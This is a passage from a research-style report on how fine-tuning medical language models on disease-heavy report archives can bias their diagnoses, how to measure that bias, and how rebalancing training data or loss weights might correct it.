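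This calculation assumes that the clinic's patients resemble the test cases. If the hospital chose clearly diseased X-rays for the test, both models will probably miss more disease in practice. Testing a consecutive series of the clinic's own patients avoids this problem but takes more work, because at 10% prevalence the clinic would have to test about 2,000 patients to include 200 with the disease.

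### Comparing token probabilities

Yes/no answers can hide a shift that has not yet crossed the threshold. If fine-tuning raises a patient's estimated probability of pneumonia from 10% to 40%, the answer is still "no". The log-odds reveal the change:

log-odds = ln P("disease") − ln P("normal")

Laubrock used this measure for the answers "AI" and "human", adding together the probabilities of different spellings of each answer. Laubrock also recorded the two answers' combined probability, and excluded results from the main comparisons if this total was below 30%. In such cases the model is mostly predicting other text, so the balance between the two answers means little.

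Subtracting the base model's log-odds of disease from the specialised model's shows how far fine-tuning shifted each case. If fine-tuning changed only the prior, every case would shift by the same amount. Overconfidence would push high log-odds higher and low log-odds lower. If the shift appears mainly in X-rays with chest drains, the specialised model has probably learned to treat the drain as evidence of disease.

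The average shift can therefore be misleading. In Laubrock's study, the log-odds for texts of the same class had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.53 before instruction training and 0.61 to 2.89 after it. Plotting the specialised model's log-odds against the base model's helps to separate a change of prior, which moves the whole line up or down, from overconfidence, which makes it steeper.

The log-odds also give a measure of discrimination that does not depend on the threshold:

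d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets higher log-odds than a randomly chosen healthy one. Calculated from log-odds, it still works when a model gives nearly every case the same answer, which happened in 23 of 36 conditions in Laubrock's study.

For models that write full reports, the tester can instead generate many reports for each case and count how many name the disease.

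### Published measures of label bias

Researchers outside medicine have developed measures for a model's tendency to prefer certain answers. Reif and Schwartz use two. The first compares the model's average probabilities with an even split:

BiasScore = ½ × the sum over all labels of |average probability of the label − 1/number of labels|

They average within each true class first, so that a surplus of diseased cases in the test set does not count as bias. The other measure is the relative standard deviation (RSD), which shows how unevenly accuracy is spread across the classes:

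RSD = standard deviation of the accuracies for each class / overall accuracy

The measures can disagree. A model that always assigns 55% probability to "disease" and 45% to "normal" has a BiasScore of only 0.05, but it diagnoses disease in every patient. Reif and Schwartz therefore recommend reporting both measures. Across the ten models and 279 tasks they tested, instruction tuning lowered RSD but often raised BiasScore, so the choice of measure can determine whether further training seems to have reduced bias.

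Neither measure gives the direction of the bias. In the invented example, if each answer counts as a probability of 0 or 1, the average probability of disease is 0.425 for the base model, which leans towards "normal", and 0.575 for the specialised model, which leans towards "disease". Both averages are 0.075 away from one half, so both models have a BiasScore of 0.075. Their RSDs are also equal, at 0.09.

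#### The Frequency Bias Index

Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*, used a measure that does keep the direction. They gave nine language models the records of 80 patients with a severely narrowed heart valve. A team of heart specialists had chosen open surgery for 24 of them and TAVR, which replaces the valve through a catheter, for the other 56. The models received each case ten times, and the researchers calculated

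Frequency Bias Index = number of TAVR recommendations by the model / number of TAVR decisions by the specialists

A value above 1 means that the model recommends TAVR too often. With the original medical reports, the index ranged from 0.95 to 1.51 and was substantially above 1 for every model except BioGPT. When the models received short summaries written by doctors and an extract from the treatment guidelines, it ranged from 0.46 to 1.23. The same models can therefore show different biases depending on how the case is presented.

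A model that recommended TAVR for everyone would score 80/56, or 1.43. The top score was higher, at 1.51, probably because of how the study handled unclear answers, which made up as much as 54% of some models' responses.

A model with an index of 1 can still make wrong recommendations. For example, a model that recommended TAVR for all 24 surgery patients and 32 of the others would have an index of 1 but agree with the specialists on only 32 of the 80 patients. The index also depends on prevalence. In the invented example, the specialised model's index for disease is 1.15 (230/200) on the test set but 3.15 (315/100) at the clinic.

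Roeschl and colleagues suggest that the models may have been trained on more online text about TAVR than about surgery. In *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews* (2025), they confirm that they used all the models without fine-tuning. The study therefore measures a bias but provides no evidence of which stage of training produced it.

### Other sources of error

Compression, like a wrong base model or a changed answer format, can produce a difference that has nothing to do with medical training. Hospitals with limited hardware may run models with weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested a model with 7 billion parameters on 67 tasks in Polish that required using software tools. The model solved 30 tasks at 8 bits and 31 at 3 bits, but the outcome changed on 15 tasks between the two. At 2 bits it solved only 10. Because similar totals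 can hide many changed answers, a compressed specialised model should not be compared with an uncompressed base model.

Test cases that appeared in training can also distort the comparison. Jeong and colleagues excluded three medical models from part of their study because the models' developers had trained them on the same exam questions. Remembering the right answers would make a specialised model seem better at recognising disease, and could hide a bias that would appear with new patients. Recent cases from patients outside the training archive are safest. Holding back some of the reports is not enough, because many patients in archives such as MIMIC-CXR have several, and the model may have trained on the others.

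Labels taken from radiology reports can also hide a bias. If a hospital's radiologists tend to overcall pneumonia, a model trained on their reports may learn to do the same, and its false diagnoses will count as correct when checked against labels from those reports. The base model would then seem to undercall. Even without such a habit, the labels are imperfect. In Lotfinia and colleagues' study, two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases scored only 86% and 82%. Follow-up scans or laboratory results are a more independent reference.

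Unanswered questions can distort the comparison if one model declines more often than the other. Lotfinia and colleagues found that counting them as wrong lowered one text-only model's accuracy from 55.3% to 49.8%. But leaving them out may mean that the two models are scored on different cases.

### Why only retraining can identify the cause

Even a careful comparison measures the combined effect of everything that changed during fine-tuning. Besides the case mix, the model may have learned from the reports to write in a new style, be more confident or always give an answer, and any of these could make it name disease more often.

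A skewed case mix would be expected to shift a model's criterion without changing its discrimination, but other causes can produce the same pattern. Dong and colleagues adjusted the internal activations of four models to make temporary copies that were readier to act, then trained each original model to imitate its copy. The criterion shifted, with no significant change in discrimination. Training on reports by unusually cautious radiologists might have a similar effect, even if the mix of patients were balanced.

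Showing that the case mix caused the shift would require the retraining experiment described earlier, in which copies of one base model differ only in the share of normal reports in their training data. Laubrock used this kind of design to study the recognition of AI-written text. Every copy was trained on the same 20,000 conversations. Some were also trained on about 2,000 judgements of who had written a text, with labels that were correct, random or based on a stereotype about formal writing. Others were given the same texts with an unrelated question, or no extra material. Laubrock trained three copies under each condition to allow for random variation.

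Because the rest of the training was the same, Laubrock could attribute differences between the groups to the added judgements. The copies with random labels and unrelated questions controlled for practice with the answer format. Training on correct labels for news articles improved the answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages, where the models tended to rate human writing as more AI-like than AI writing. Training on one hospital's reports could likewise have a different effect at another clinic, so a retrained medical model would need testing on that clinic's cases.

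For a case-mix experiment, Bayes' rule predicts the size of the effect. If copies of the base model were trained on sets with 20%, 50% and 80% disease, and the reports for each diagnosis looked the same in all three, the log-odds of disease for every test case should rise by ln 4, or about 1.39, from each set to the next. Shifts close to that size would be strong evidence that the models had learned the case mix. If all the copies shifted equally from the base model, the cause would have to be something else in the reports or the training.

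## What have comparisons of medical models with general models found?

A brief search found no study showing that training on reports dominated by disease shifts a specialised model's diagnoses away from those of its base model. Bumgardner and colleagues changed the training text of their CT model, but its base model, Llama, cannot read scans, so it cannot serve as a baseline. Most comparisons of medical and general models measure accuracy, and one measures the style of the answers. They do not count how often each model names disease in healthy patients, though some of their results are indirectly relevant.

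### Training on abnormal scans

The closest thing to a test case is MedGemma, a family of medical models that Google made from its general-purpose Gemma 3 models. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) lists the training data for the 4-billion-parameter version, which takes images as well as text. The data include 231,483 chest X-ray examples from MIMIC-CXR and about 108,000 single slices from CT and MRI scans. Google chose about 95% of those slices because a radiologist's report had linked that slice to an abnormal finding.

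This is a practical way to find examples of disease, since radiologists have little reason to single out a normal slice. But a model that learned the case mix of these slices would be biased toward reporting an abnormality in nearly every CT or MRI image. Google did not test whether the selection had this effect. Anyone could test it by running MedGemma and Gemma 3 on normal slices, since both models are open to download. A higher rate of false findings from MedGemma would fit the explanation but not prove it, because its training also included other medical images and reinforcement learning.

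Google compared the two models on chest X-rays. The scores below are F1 scores, averaged over five conditions for the first three tests and three for the last.

| Test set | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, labels checked by radiologists | 81.2 | 88.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR, original labels | 26.7 | 40.5 |
| CheXpert | 32.6 | 48.1 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 32.0 | 50.1 |

MedGemma scored higher on all four tests, but a model can also raise its F1 by naming disease more often. The two MIMIC-CXR rows show how much F1 depends on prevalence. The first of these tests leaves out any condition whose label is missing or uncertain, so most of the remaining labels are positive. The second counts those conditions as absent, so positives are rare. At the label rates of the whole archive, a program that named all five conditions in every patient would score about 80 under the first rule and about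 26 under the second.

Gemma 3's scores are close to both figures. It may have named disease in most patients, though other patterns of answers could produce the same scores. The comparison is also approximate, because patients in the standard MIMIC-CXR test set are sicker than those in the full archive. Sicker patients would raise the score for naming every condition, so it is unclear how far MedGemma's 40.5 exceeds that score.

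A radiologist also compared MedGemma's reports with the original ones for 306 MIMIC-CXR cases. MedGemma's report was at least as good in 68% of normal cases and 49% of abnormal ones. An invented finding would usually make a report on a normal X-ray worse than the original, so overcalling probably affected no more than about a third of the normal cases. However, the radiologist knew which reports came from the model. The radiologist also did not rate any reports from Gemma 3, so the ratings can't be used to measure a shift from the base model.

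Google ran MedGemma at a temperature of zero on the medical tests, so it always picked the most probable token, but generally ran the other models at their default settings. Some of the gap could therefore also come from the different decoding settings.

### When learning the case mix improves the score

Learning the case mix makes a model more accurate when the training and test patients come from the same source. MedGemma's largest gain may come partly from this. Google trained it on 199,258 photographs of the retina from EyePACS, a collection of images graded for diabetic eye disease, and tested it on 3,161 other patients from the same collection. The models chose one of five grades, from no disease to the most severe. Gemma 3 4B was right in 14.4% of cases and MedGemma 4B in 64.9%.

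Guessing at random would give 20%, so Gemma 3 probably favoured grades that were uncommon among these patients. MedGemma could have improved a good deal just by learning which grades were common. Google's figures do not separate this effect from better reading of the images.

A comparison is stricter when the test data come from a source not used in training. MedGemma still scored well above Gemma 3 on two such datasets, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14. In simulated consultations based on hospital records that Google had not used in development, the text-only version with 27 billion parameters got 46.0% of diagnoses right, compared with 35.2% for its base model. But Google specialised that version on medical questions and answers instead of clinical reports, so its results are weak evidence of how training on a report archive affects a model.

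Other medical models have done less well. Dorfner, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) found that biomedical models were often no better than general ones on medical data new to them. Jeong and colleagues, who compared medical models with their base models, also describe the effect of medical training as limited. Both studies concern accuracy, but medical training can change a model's diagnostic bias without changing its accuracy, as in the invented hospital example.

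#### Coverage of rare diagnoses

Average accuracy can also hide a benefit for rare diseases. In *MIMIC-SR-ICD11*, Wu, Wang and Rus (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite hospital discharge notes as if the patients were describing their own symptoms, producing 119,178 accounts that covered 118 diagnoses. They fine-tuned seven medical models on these accounts and compared them with four general models, including GPT-5, all of which received only a prompt listing the possible diagnoses. Each model ranked the diagnoses for 1,514 patients.

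| Average score | General models | Medical models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis in the top three | 61.9% | 50.4% |
| Correct diagnosis in the top ten | 81.1% | 74.5% |
| F1 for the top ten, with every diagnosis weighted equally | 16.3 | 26.0 |

On average, the general models ranked the correct diagnosis near the top more often. The medical models covered rare diagnoses better, scoring higher when rare diagnoses counted as much as common ones. But individual models differed widely. The best medical model, the 8-billion-parameter MMedLLaMA, put the correct diagnosis in its top ten for 89.4% of patients, compared with 83.8% for GPT-5.

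This comparison does not isolate the benefit of medical training, because only the medical models had been trained on the task, and the study does not compare any of them with its base model. Fine-tuning a general model on the same accounts might have helped it just as much. The mix of cases is known in outline, and heart, digestive and lung diseases are the most common. Every account comes from a hospital patient with a diagnosis, so the study measures accuracy only in sick people and cannot show whether the models diagnose disease in healthy people.

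It does contain a hint that the fine-tuned models preferred certain diagnoses. Wu and colleagues scored each diagnosis with

score = log p(diagnosis | account) − log p(diagnosis | no account)

where both terms are averages per token. The second term is high for diagnoses that the model finds probable before it has any information about the patient. For the two models they examined in detail, MedAlpaca and MedGemma, subtracting it roughly doubled both the share of correct diagnoses near the top and the F1. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing a bias towards frequent diagnoses.

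Their explanation does not fit prior shift very well. If the test patients had the same case mix as the training patients, the frequency of each diagnosis would be useful information, and a model that had learned it correctly should have become less accurate without it. The improvement suggests that the models favoured some diagnoses more strongly than the case mix warranted, or favoured them for another reason, such as familiar wording.

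Results for single diagnoses were also extreme. MedGemma included unspecified low blood pressure in its top five diagnoses for every patient who had it, but did not include congestive heart failure for any patient who had that condition. A strong preference for particular labels could produce this pattern. To confirm this, we would need to know how many patients without low blood pressure also received that diagnosis from MedGemma, but Wu and colleagues report only how often MedGemma listed it for patients who had it.

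### Uneven effects across diseases

Medical training might also shift a model towards some groups of diseases and away from others. In *H-DDx*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared two medical models with their base models on 730 synthetic patients from a collection covering 49 diseases. Each model listed the five most likely diagnoses based on a patient's age, sex, symptoms and history.

The score gives partial credit for near misses. It uses ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, and expands each diagnosis by adding the broader groups that contain it. Influenza, for example, can have the code J11.1, which lies within category J11, the section for influenza and pneumonia, and the chapter for respiratory diseases. Pneumonia (J18) shares that section and chapter. If the correct answer is influenza and a model answers only pneumonia, two of the model's three entries are right,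 and they match two of the four correct entries. The F1 is then 57 out of 100, whereas exact matching would give zero.

The table shows how each medical model's score differed from that of its base model.

| Disease group | MediPhi, from Phi-3.5-mini | MedGemma 27B, from Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | +3.39 | +0.85 |
| Blood | +10.15 | +3.55 |
| Digestive | +8.07 | −4.15 |
| Respiratory | +5.66 | −2.50 |
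| Mental and behavioural | +2.52 | +2.26 |
| Tumours | +1.91 | −0.46 |
| Circulatory | +0.84 | +0.69 |
| Nervous system | −0.77 | −2.81 |
| Injury and poisoning | −1.28 | +1.06 |
| Infectious | −3.44 | −0.02 |

The two models moved in opposite directions on four of the nine groups, so medical training had no single effect. Lim and colleagues suggest that the result for each group depends on how well the training data match that group, but they did not examine either model's training data, so this is untested.

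MediPhi's gains could reflect better recognition of blood, digestive and respiratory diseases, or they could arise from naming those diseases more often. The share of patients for whom the correct diagnosis was among the five rose only from 65.5% to 66.6%, or about eight more patients. MediPhi ranked 20th of 22 models on that measure but second on the score with partial credit. It therefore listed more diagnoses that were close to the reference answers but found the actual disease only slightly more often.

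For example, one patient had bronchiectasis, a permanent widening of the airways. MediPhi missed it and listed pneumonia, bronchitis, tuberculosis, pulmonary embolism and lung cancer. It scored 57 because several of these were on the reference list of plausible alternatives. GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis but scored 21 because the rest of its list matched poorly. A model that tended to name common lung diseases for any patient with a cough would score well under this system.

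The published scores measure only accuracy, so they cannot distinguish a learned tendency to name certain disease groups from better recognition of those diseases. Counting how often each model named each group in patients with and without the diseases would tell them apart. The scores also cannot show whether the models overdiagnose healthy people, because every patient was ill and the prompt required five diagnoses.

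The smaller changes may also be due to chance, as Lim and colleagues give no margins of error for them. Part of MedGemma's 0.85-point gain over Gemma 3 27B could also come from compression, because they ran Gemma with its weights compressed to 4 bits and MedGemma uncompressed.

#### Is there a pull towards one specialty?

If fine-tuning taught a model the mix of diseases in its training data, a model trained only on cardiology should predict heart disease more often than one trained only on neurology. Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?*. They sorted 24,306 medical exam questions into 15 specialties, chose six, and fine-tuned copies of the same general models on one specialty at a time. This let them control the mix of specialties in the training data, but they did not record how many questions described healthy patients.

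Training on any of the six specialties improved accuracy on all of them. Llama 3.1 8B answered 65.5% of the test questions correctly before fine-tuning, and its six copies, each fine-tuned on one specialty, averaged between 69.3% and 72.8%. The copy trained on neurology answered 69.9% of the cardiology questions correctly, compared with 69.3% for the copy trained on cardiology.

In Yan and colleagues' table, the neurology copy had the highest score on neurology, although they emphasise that none of the copies did best on its own specialty. Each specialty had only 74 to 102 test questions, so a difference of one point is about one question and the ranking means little.

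More training data in the same specialty did not help much. When Yan and colleagues cut the cardiology set from 3,000 questions to 913, the model's average score was 73.0%, compared with 72.8% for the full set. The model trained on the smaller set also scored higher on cardiology, where the larger set should have helped if the model had mainly been learning facts about the heart.

The researchers then measured the probability that the models gave to clinical terms in the test questions. In another model, Mistral, fine-tuning raised the log-probability of terms from the training specialty by an average of 0.09, which makes a term about 9% more probable. Terms from the other five specialties rose by the same amount, so on average there was no added pull towards the training specialty. The log-probability stayed level or fell slightly in five of the 36 combinations of training and test specialty.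 Fine-tuning on social science questions lowered the log-probability of medical terms by about 0.30, so extra training alone does not explain the rise.

This fits the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which training on medical textbooks quickly made medical words more probable in general. Yan and colleagues also conclude that the model shifts from general to medical language rather than learning one specialty. Their result counts against the idea that fine-tuning on a narrow set of cases strongly biases a model towards those diseases.

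This result is compatible with a broader lean towards disease. Exam questions in every specialty tend to describe someone who is ill, so a model could learn to predict illness from any of the six sets, with a similar increase across specialties. The measured terms came from the text of the questions and also included symptoms and procedures. A model may assign a higher probability to the word "infarction" in a question without diagnosing more heart attacks. The study therefore measures accuracy and vocabulary, and a test of diagnostic bias would need to count the diagnoses in the models' answers.

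### More confident wording

A model's style can change even if its diagnoses do not. Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, gave 200 real patient questions to three medical models and three general ones. Three other language models judged the answers for six kinds of risky language, such as doses, instructions about treatment, and confident claims. They rated the possible harm of each on a scale from 0 to 5, assuming the patient acted on the answer.

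Overall risk hardly differed. The highest rating in each answer averaged between 1.24 and 1.43 for all six models, with overlapping margins of error. The table shows that the mix of risky language did change. Asterisks mark differences that remained statistically significant after correction for 18 tests.

| Change in average rating, medical minus general | BioMistral, against Mistral | OpenBioLLM, against Phi-3.5-mini | Med42, against Llama 3.1 |
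|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident assertions | +0.195* | +0.255* | −0.093 |
| High-risk medicines | −0.154* | −0.086* | +0.020 |
| Doses | −0.083 | −0.169* | −0.125* |
| Urgency of seeking care | −0.155* | +0.028 | −0.020 |
| Treatment instructions | −0.034 | −0.029 | +0.032 |
| Drugs that should not be combined | −0.009 | +0.005 | −0.002 |

BioMistral and OpenBioLLM made stronger assertions than their general counterparts, while Med42 did not. Doshi defines an overconfident assertion as a definite claim about a diagnosis, a prognosis or the absence of danger, with no hedge such as "may" or "possibly" in the same sentence or the next one. "You have pneumonia" and "this is nothing to worry about" would both count. On the rating scale, unjustified reassurance about serious symptoms counts as more harmful than an unjustified diagnosis. A model could therefore get a higher rating whether it diagnoses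 disease too readily or misses it.

The judges did not have to decide whether a claim was true. In a separate check on 50 of the questions, the risk ratings had almost no correlation (−0.065) with the number of facts missing from an answer that doctors considered essential. Doshi's results therefore concern style rather than accuracy or diagnostic bias.

An overconfident answer may have little to do with the patient's diagnosis. In one example, a patient asked whether a gel would not have worked if the problem had been bacterial vaginosis. Mistral gave a hedged answer and mentioned other possible causes. BioMistral stated twice that the gel was not recommended for genital warts, which the patient had not mentioned. These statements added two points to BioMistral's overconfidence rating, but they seem to reflect a failure to follow the question more than a tendency to diagnose disease.

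The judges also disagreed about what counted as overconfident. Their agreement on the severity of these assertions was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For both the Mistral and Phi pairs, two judges found a clear increase and one found none, but the dissenting judge was different for each pair. As further support, Doshi cites a score based only on the four categories with better agreement. That score leaves out overconfidence, so it cannot confirm that overconfidence rose.

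#### Are the general models the true base models?

None of the three pairs seems to match a medical model with its exact base model. OpenBioLLM has 8 billion parameters and is based on Llama 3, while Phi-3.5-mini has 3.8 billion and a different architecture. Doshi acknowledges this and presents the two as models of roughly similar size.

The models in each of the other two pairs share an architecture but probably weren't built from the same base model. Med42's base model was an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, according to Jeong and colleagues, but Doshi compares it with Llama 3.1. BioMistral appeared in February 2024, about three months before the version of Mistral in the comparison, so it must be based on an earlier version. Changes that the general models' developers made between versions could therefore explain some of the differences.

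The conditions were otherwise well matched. All six models received the same neutral system prompt, ran with the same 4-bit compression and always output the most probable next token.

Doshi suggests that BioMistral and OpenBioLLM picked up a confident tone from continued pretraining on biomedical text, and that Med42 avoided it because its developers used clinical instruction tuning. Doshi compared only three pairs of models, too few to separate the effect of training type from that of other differences between the models. BioMistral's added training text came from research papers, not reports on a hospital's patients, and Doshi did not examine the mix of diseases in any of the training sets. To test whether the change in style came from the training text, Doshi proposes counting the confident phrases and doses in the text used to train BioMistral and OpenBioLLM.

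## Can the bias be prevented by changing the training data or the training objective?

Developers can change the case mix that a model learns by discarding some reports, repeating others, or giving some more weight in the loss. In theory the three methods do the same thing. Suppose a share p of the archive's reports describe disease, and each of these counts w times as much as a normal report. For findings that fit both diagnoses equally well, the loss is proportional to

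−w p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

where q is the model's probability of disease. The loss is lowest when

q / (1 − q) = w × p / (1 − p)

The weight therefore multiplies the model's odds of disease by w. Keeping only a fraction w of the disease reports, or showing each normal report 1/w times, has the same effect.

To match a clinic, w should equal the clinic's odds of disease divided by the archive's. In the earlier example, with 80% disease in the archive and 10% at the clinic, w is 1/36. For an archive of 10,000 reports, the methods would give the following results.

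| Method | For a mix with 50% disease | For a mix with 10% disease |
|---|---|---|
| Discard disease reports | Keep 2,000 of 8,000 | Keep 222 of 8,000 |
| Repeat normal reports | Show each of the 2,000 four times | Show each of the 2,000 36 times |
| Reweight the loss | Count each disease report as 1/4 | Count each disease report as 1/36 |

An even split between ill and healthy patients, a common target, is correct only for a clinic where half the patients are ill. At a clinic where 10% are ill, a model trained on an even split gives odds of disease that are nine times too high. For findings with a likelihood ratio of 3, it would give a 75% probability of disease instead of the correct 25%. On a ward where 80% of patients are ill, the same model would underestimate the probability of disease.

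One practical advantage of training on equal numbers of reports with and without the disease is that a clinic can correct the model's odds after training. The model's odds equal the likelihood ratio, so the clinic can multiply them by the odds of disease among its own patients.

### Discarding reports from the larger group

In *EEG-Language Pretraining for Highly Label-Efficient Clinical Phenotyping*, Gijsen and Ritter (2025) trained models to match recordings of brain activity with the doctors' reports on them. In the Temple University archive, where abnormal recordings far outnumber normal ones, they found 7,526 normal recordings and randomly selected the same number of abnormal ones.

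To sort the recordings, they had a Llama model summarise each report in one sentence, then searched the summaries for phrases that meant normal or abnormal. They dropped every report that the search could not classify. Some of these were probably doubtful cases, where a prior has the most influence, so the filter may have changed more than the balance of normal and abnormal reports.

The resulting model could tell normal from abnormal recordings with a balanced accuracy of 84% without further training. But Gijsen and Ritter did not train a second model on the full archive, so the study does not show whether the subsampling helped. They call for a careful study of how the frequency of each pathology in the reports affects performance.

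They also tested their model on recordings from Pakistan, where 83.8% of the training set was normal. If that is the usual mix there, a model that had learned to expect equal numbers of normal and abnormal recordings would start with odds of abnormality about five times too high. They could not have detected this error, because they fitted a new classifier to the Pakistani labels and scored it mainly on how well it ranked the recordings.

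Discarding reports also removes information a model could have learned from. For example, reports in the Temple archive rarely mention spikes over the left frontal and temporal lobes, and the model failed to locate such spikes in one recording. Randomly discarding abnormal reports would make these findings even rarer.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 70 billion parameters to diagnose hospital patients from their notes. Diagnostic accuracy was at least 33% when they trained on all 17,057 notes, compared with 24% when they trained on a random tenth. The cut applied equally to every disease, so it shows the effect of losing cases in general. Duplicating the remaining tenth to restore the original number of notes raised accuracy only to 28%, because repetition could not replace the variety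 of the missing patients.

### Adding reports of rare findings

Repeating reports keeps all the data but makes memorisation more likely. A model trained dozens of times on the same few reports of a condition may learn their incidental wording and then miss the condition in a new patient's report.

A better approach is to find new reports of rare conditions, as Singh, Macrae and colleagues (2025) did in *Neu-RadBERT for Enhanced Diagnosis of Brain Injuries and Conditions*. Neu-RadBERT is a small language model that detects 11 abnormalities in brain scan reports. Only eight of the 1,000 labelled reports they started with described microbleeds, so they searched for 200 new reports on four rare conditions and labelled them by hand. They call this oversampling, although the term usually means repeating examples. To reach the same share by repetition, they would have needed about six copies of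 each microbleed report, and the model would have seen each report about 60 times over the ten passes of training.

They then used a separate random sample to test versions trained with and without the extra reports. The first four conditions in the table are the ones they searched for. The last column gives the score of a program that never reports the condition.

| Condition | Share of labelled reports, before and after | Accuracy without extra reports | Accuracy with extra reports | Always answering "no" |
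|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microbleeds | 0.8%, 4.6% | – | – | – |
| Subdural haemorrhage | 2.9%, 5.5% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| Anoxic brain injury | 5.0%, 6.1% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Intracranial hypertension | 4.4%, 4.0% | 97.4% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Acute brain injury (any kind) | 35.8%, 40.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 73.5% |

The test sample contained no microbleeds, so the largest change in the case mix went untested. Accuracy rose for five of the other ten conditions, fell for three and stayed the same for two. No change was larger than about three reports. The gain for intracranial hypertension cannot come from a larger share of cases, because its share fell slightly. The version with extra reports also had more training data, which could explain some of the gains.

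Another set of scores suggests that the extra reports did not stop the undercalling. On a held-out part of the enlarged set, the final model had an accuracy of 93.75% for subdural haemorrhage. Its positive predictive value, averaged over "yes" and "no" answers in proportion to their frequency, was 87.89%, which is 0.9375 squared. A model that answers "no" to every report would get these scores. The scores for brain oedema and intracranial hypertension fit the same pattern. The model apparently never named any of the three conditions on these reports, although the search had targeted two of them. It must have done better on subdural haemorrhage in the separate sample, where it beat the score for always answering "no".

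The extra reports also changed the frequency of conditions that nobody had searched for. Of the 200 additions, 133 described an acute brain injury, which raised the share of such injuries in the set to 41%, compared with 26.5% in the test sample. Patients often have several conditions at once, so it is hard to correct the frequency of one without changing that of another.

Developers can also add normal examples. In the training data for *TotalFM* (2026), a model that matches organs on CT scans with text, about 60% of the pairs described disease. Its developers looked for organs that were visible on a scan but not mentioned in the report, assumed they were normal, and paired them with template sentences such as "no significant abnormality". This added about 110,000 normal pairs without discarding any abnormal ones. But a radiologist may leave out a minor abnormality, so some of the new labels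 are probably wrong. The fixed wording could also let a model recognise normal examples by their style.

Training data can be severely imbalanced even for a specialised task. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* oversampled the reports that concluded there were no findings, which made up only 4.4% of its training reports.

### Giving difficult or abnormal text more weight

Weighting the loss avoids discarding or duplicating reports. *Med3D-R1* (2026), which trains a model on the CT-RATE archive of chest scans, weights sentences instead of patients. Another language model labels each sentence normal or abnormal, and each token in an abnormal sentence counts λ times as much in the loss as one in a normal sentence, where λ > 1.

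By the same calculation as before, this should multiply the odds of writing an abnormal sentence by roughly λ wherever the scan is ambiguous, which should raise sensitivity but also produce more false findings. The right λ is hard to choose because it depends on whether one counts sentences or tokens. *Med3D-R1* reports 1.22 normal sentences for each abnormal one, whereas Bumgardner and colleagues estimated that normal anatomy takes up about 90% of the tokens in the same archive.

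*JIMA*, short for joint imbalance adaptation, adjusts how often a model practises each example. Wu, Huang and Huang (2024), in *Joint Imbalance Adaptation for Radiology Report Generation*, measured the difficulty of a chest X-ray report by how far down the model's list of likely words the correct words came. They sorted the training examples from hardest to easiest and trained on a share c of them, starting from the hardest. After each round they updated the share:

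new c = old c × (1 − relative improvement in performance), up to a maximum of 1

If performance improves by 10%, for instance, c falls from 1 to 0.9 and the model skips the easiest tenth of the examples. If performance then drops, easy examples return. Standard normal reports are usually easy, so the model should train on them less.

Wu and colleagues reported results for normal and abnormal cases separately. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how many of the model's words also appear in the radiologist's report.

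| Archive | Cases | Best earlier model | JIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | Normal | 51.83 | 52.65 |
| Indiana | Abnormal | 44.25 | 45.41 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Normal | 41.42 | 41.79 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Abnormal | 35.66 | 37.81 |

JIMA improved more on abnormal cases without doing worse on normal ones. Two health professionals compared its reports with those of an earlier model, without knowing which was which, and both preferred JIMA by wider margins on abnormal cases. On those cases, one preferred JIMA 19 times to 9 and the other 29 times to 10. On normal cases, the margins were 13 to 12 and 21 to 14.

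However, word overlap is a poor measure of diagnostic bias. A report that invents a small effusion in an otherwise normal chest can still share most of its words with the original. JIMA also differs from the earlier models in design, so testing it with and without the hard-to-easy schedule better isolates the schedule's effect. The gains in that test were modest, at about 6% for moderately common words and 3% for moderately common labels. The schedule did not help with the rarest words, which the model still struggled to produce.

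It is also unclear whether most of the training reports were normal or abnormal. Wu and colleagues class 86% of MIMIC-CXR reports as normal in their table but describe abnormal reports as the majority in their text, and 33% of reports are "no finding" under the archive's own labels. A method that favours hard examples can run without knowing the correct figure, but without it nobody can tell whether the method moved the model towards or away from the true prevalence.

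### Adding constraints on the labels

Developers can also leave the examples unchanged and add terms to the loss that penalise uneven use of labels. Zhao, Yang and Chen (2025) did this in *Debiasing the Fine-Grained Classification Task in LLMs with Bias-Aware PEFT* for tasks such as detecting emotions in social media posts. They had noticed that models scored labels that are common words, such as "anger", higher than rarer ones, such as "anticipation".

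The method trains part of a single middle layer, less than 1% of the model's parameters, and adds two terms to the training objective. An equalising term pulls the labels' average scores towards each other, separately for texts that have the label and texts that don't. A separating term pushes each label's two averages apart, so that the model distinguishes better between texts with and without it.

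The method usually matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, and it did less damage to general language ability. For one model, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on ordinary text was 13.6 before training, 13.5 after training with the method and 34.3 after training with adapters.

Zhao and colleagues also removed each term in turn. The scores are F1 for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters.

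| Terms added to the loss | TweetEmotion | GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.6 | 49.9 |
| Equalising only | 68.3 | 37.8 |
| Separating only | 73.6 | 54.6 |
| Both | 75.9 | 56.2 |

Most of the benefit came from better separation. Equalising the scores alone barely helped on one dataset and did serious harm on the other.

No one seems to have tried these constraints on clinical reports, where they call for caution because some diagnoses really are more common than others. A model should need less evidence to name a common diagnosis. In MIMIC-CXR, for example, radiologists reported pleural effusion nearly six times as often as pneumothorax. A term that pulls the average scores for the two together would remove some of the information about how common each one is, much as an even training mix does. The separating term looks more promising for medicine because it rewards a model for using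 the evidence.

### Reinforcement learning that favours rare domains

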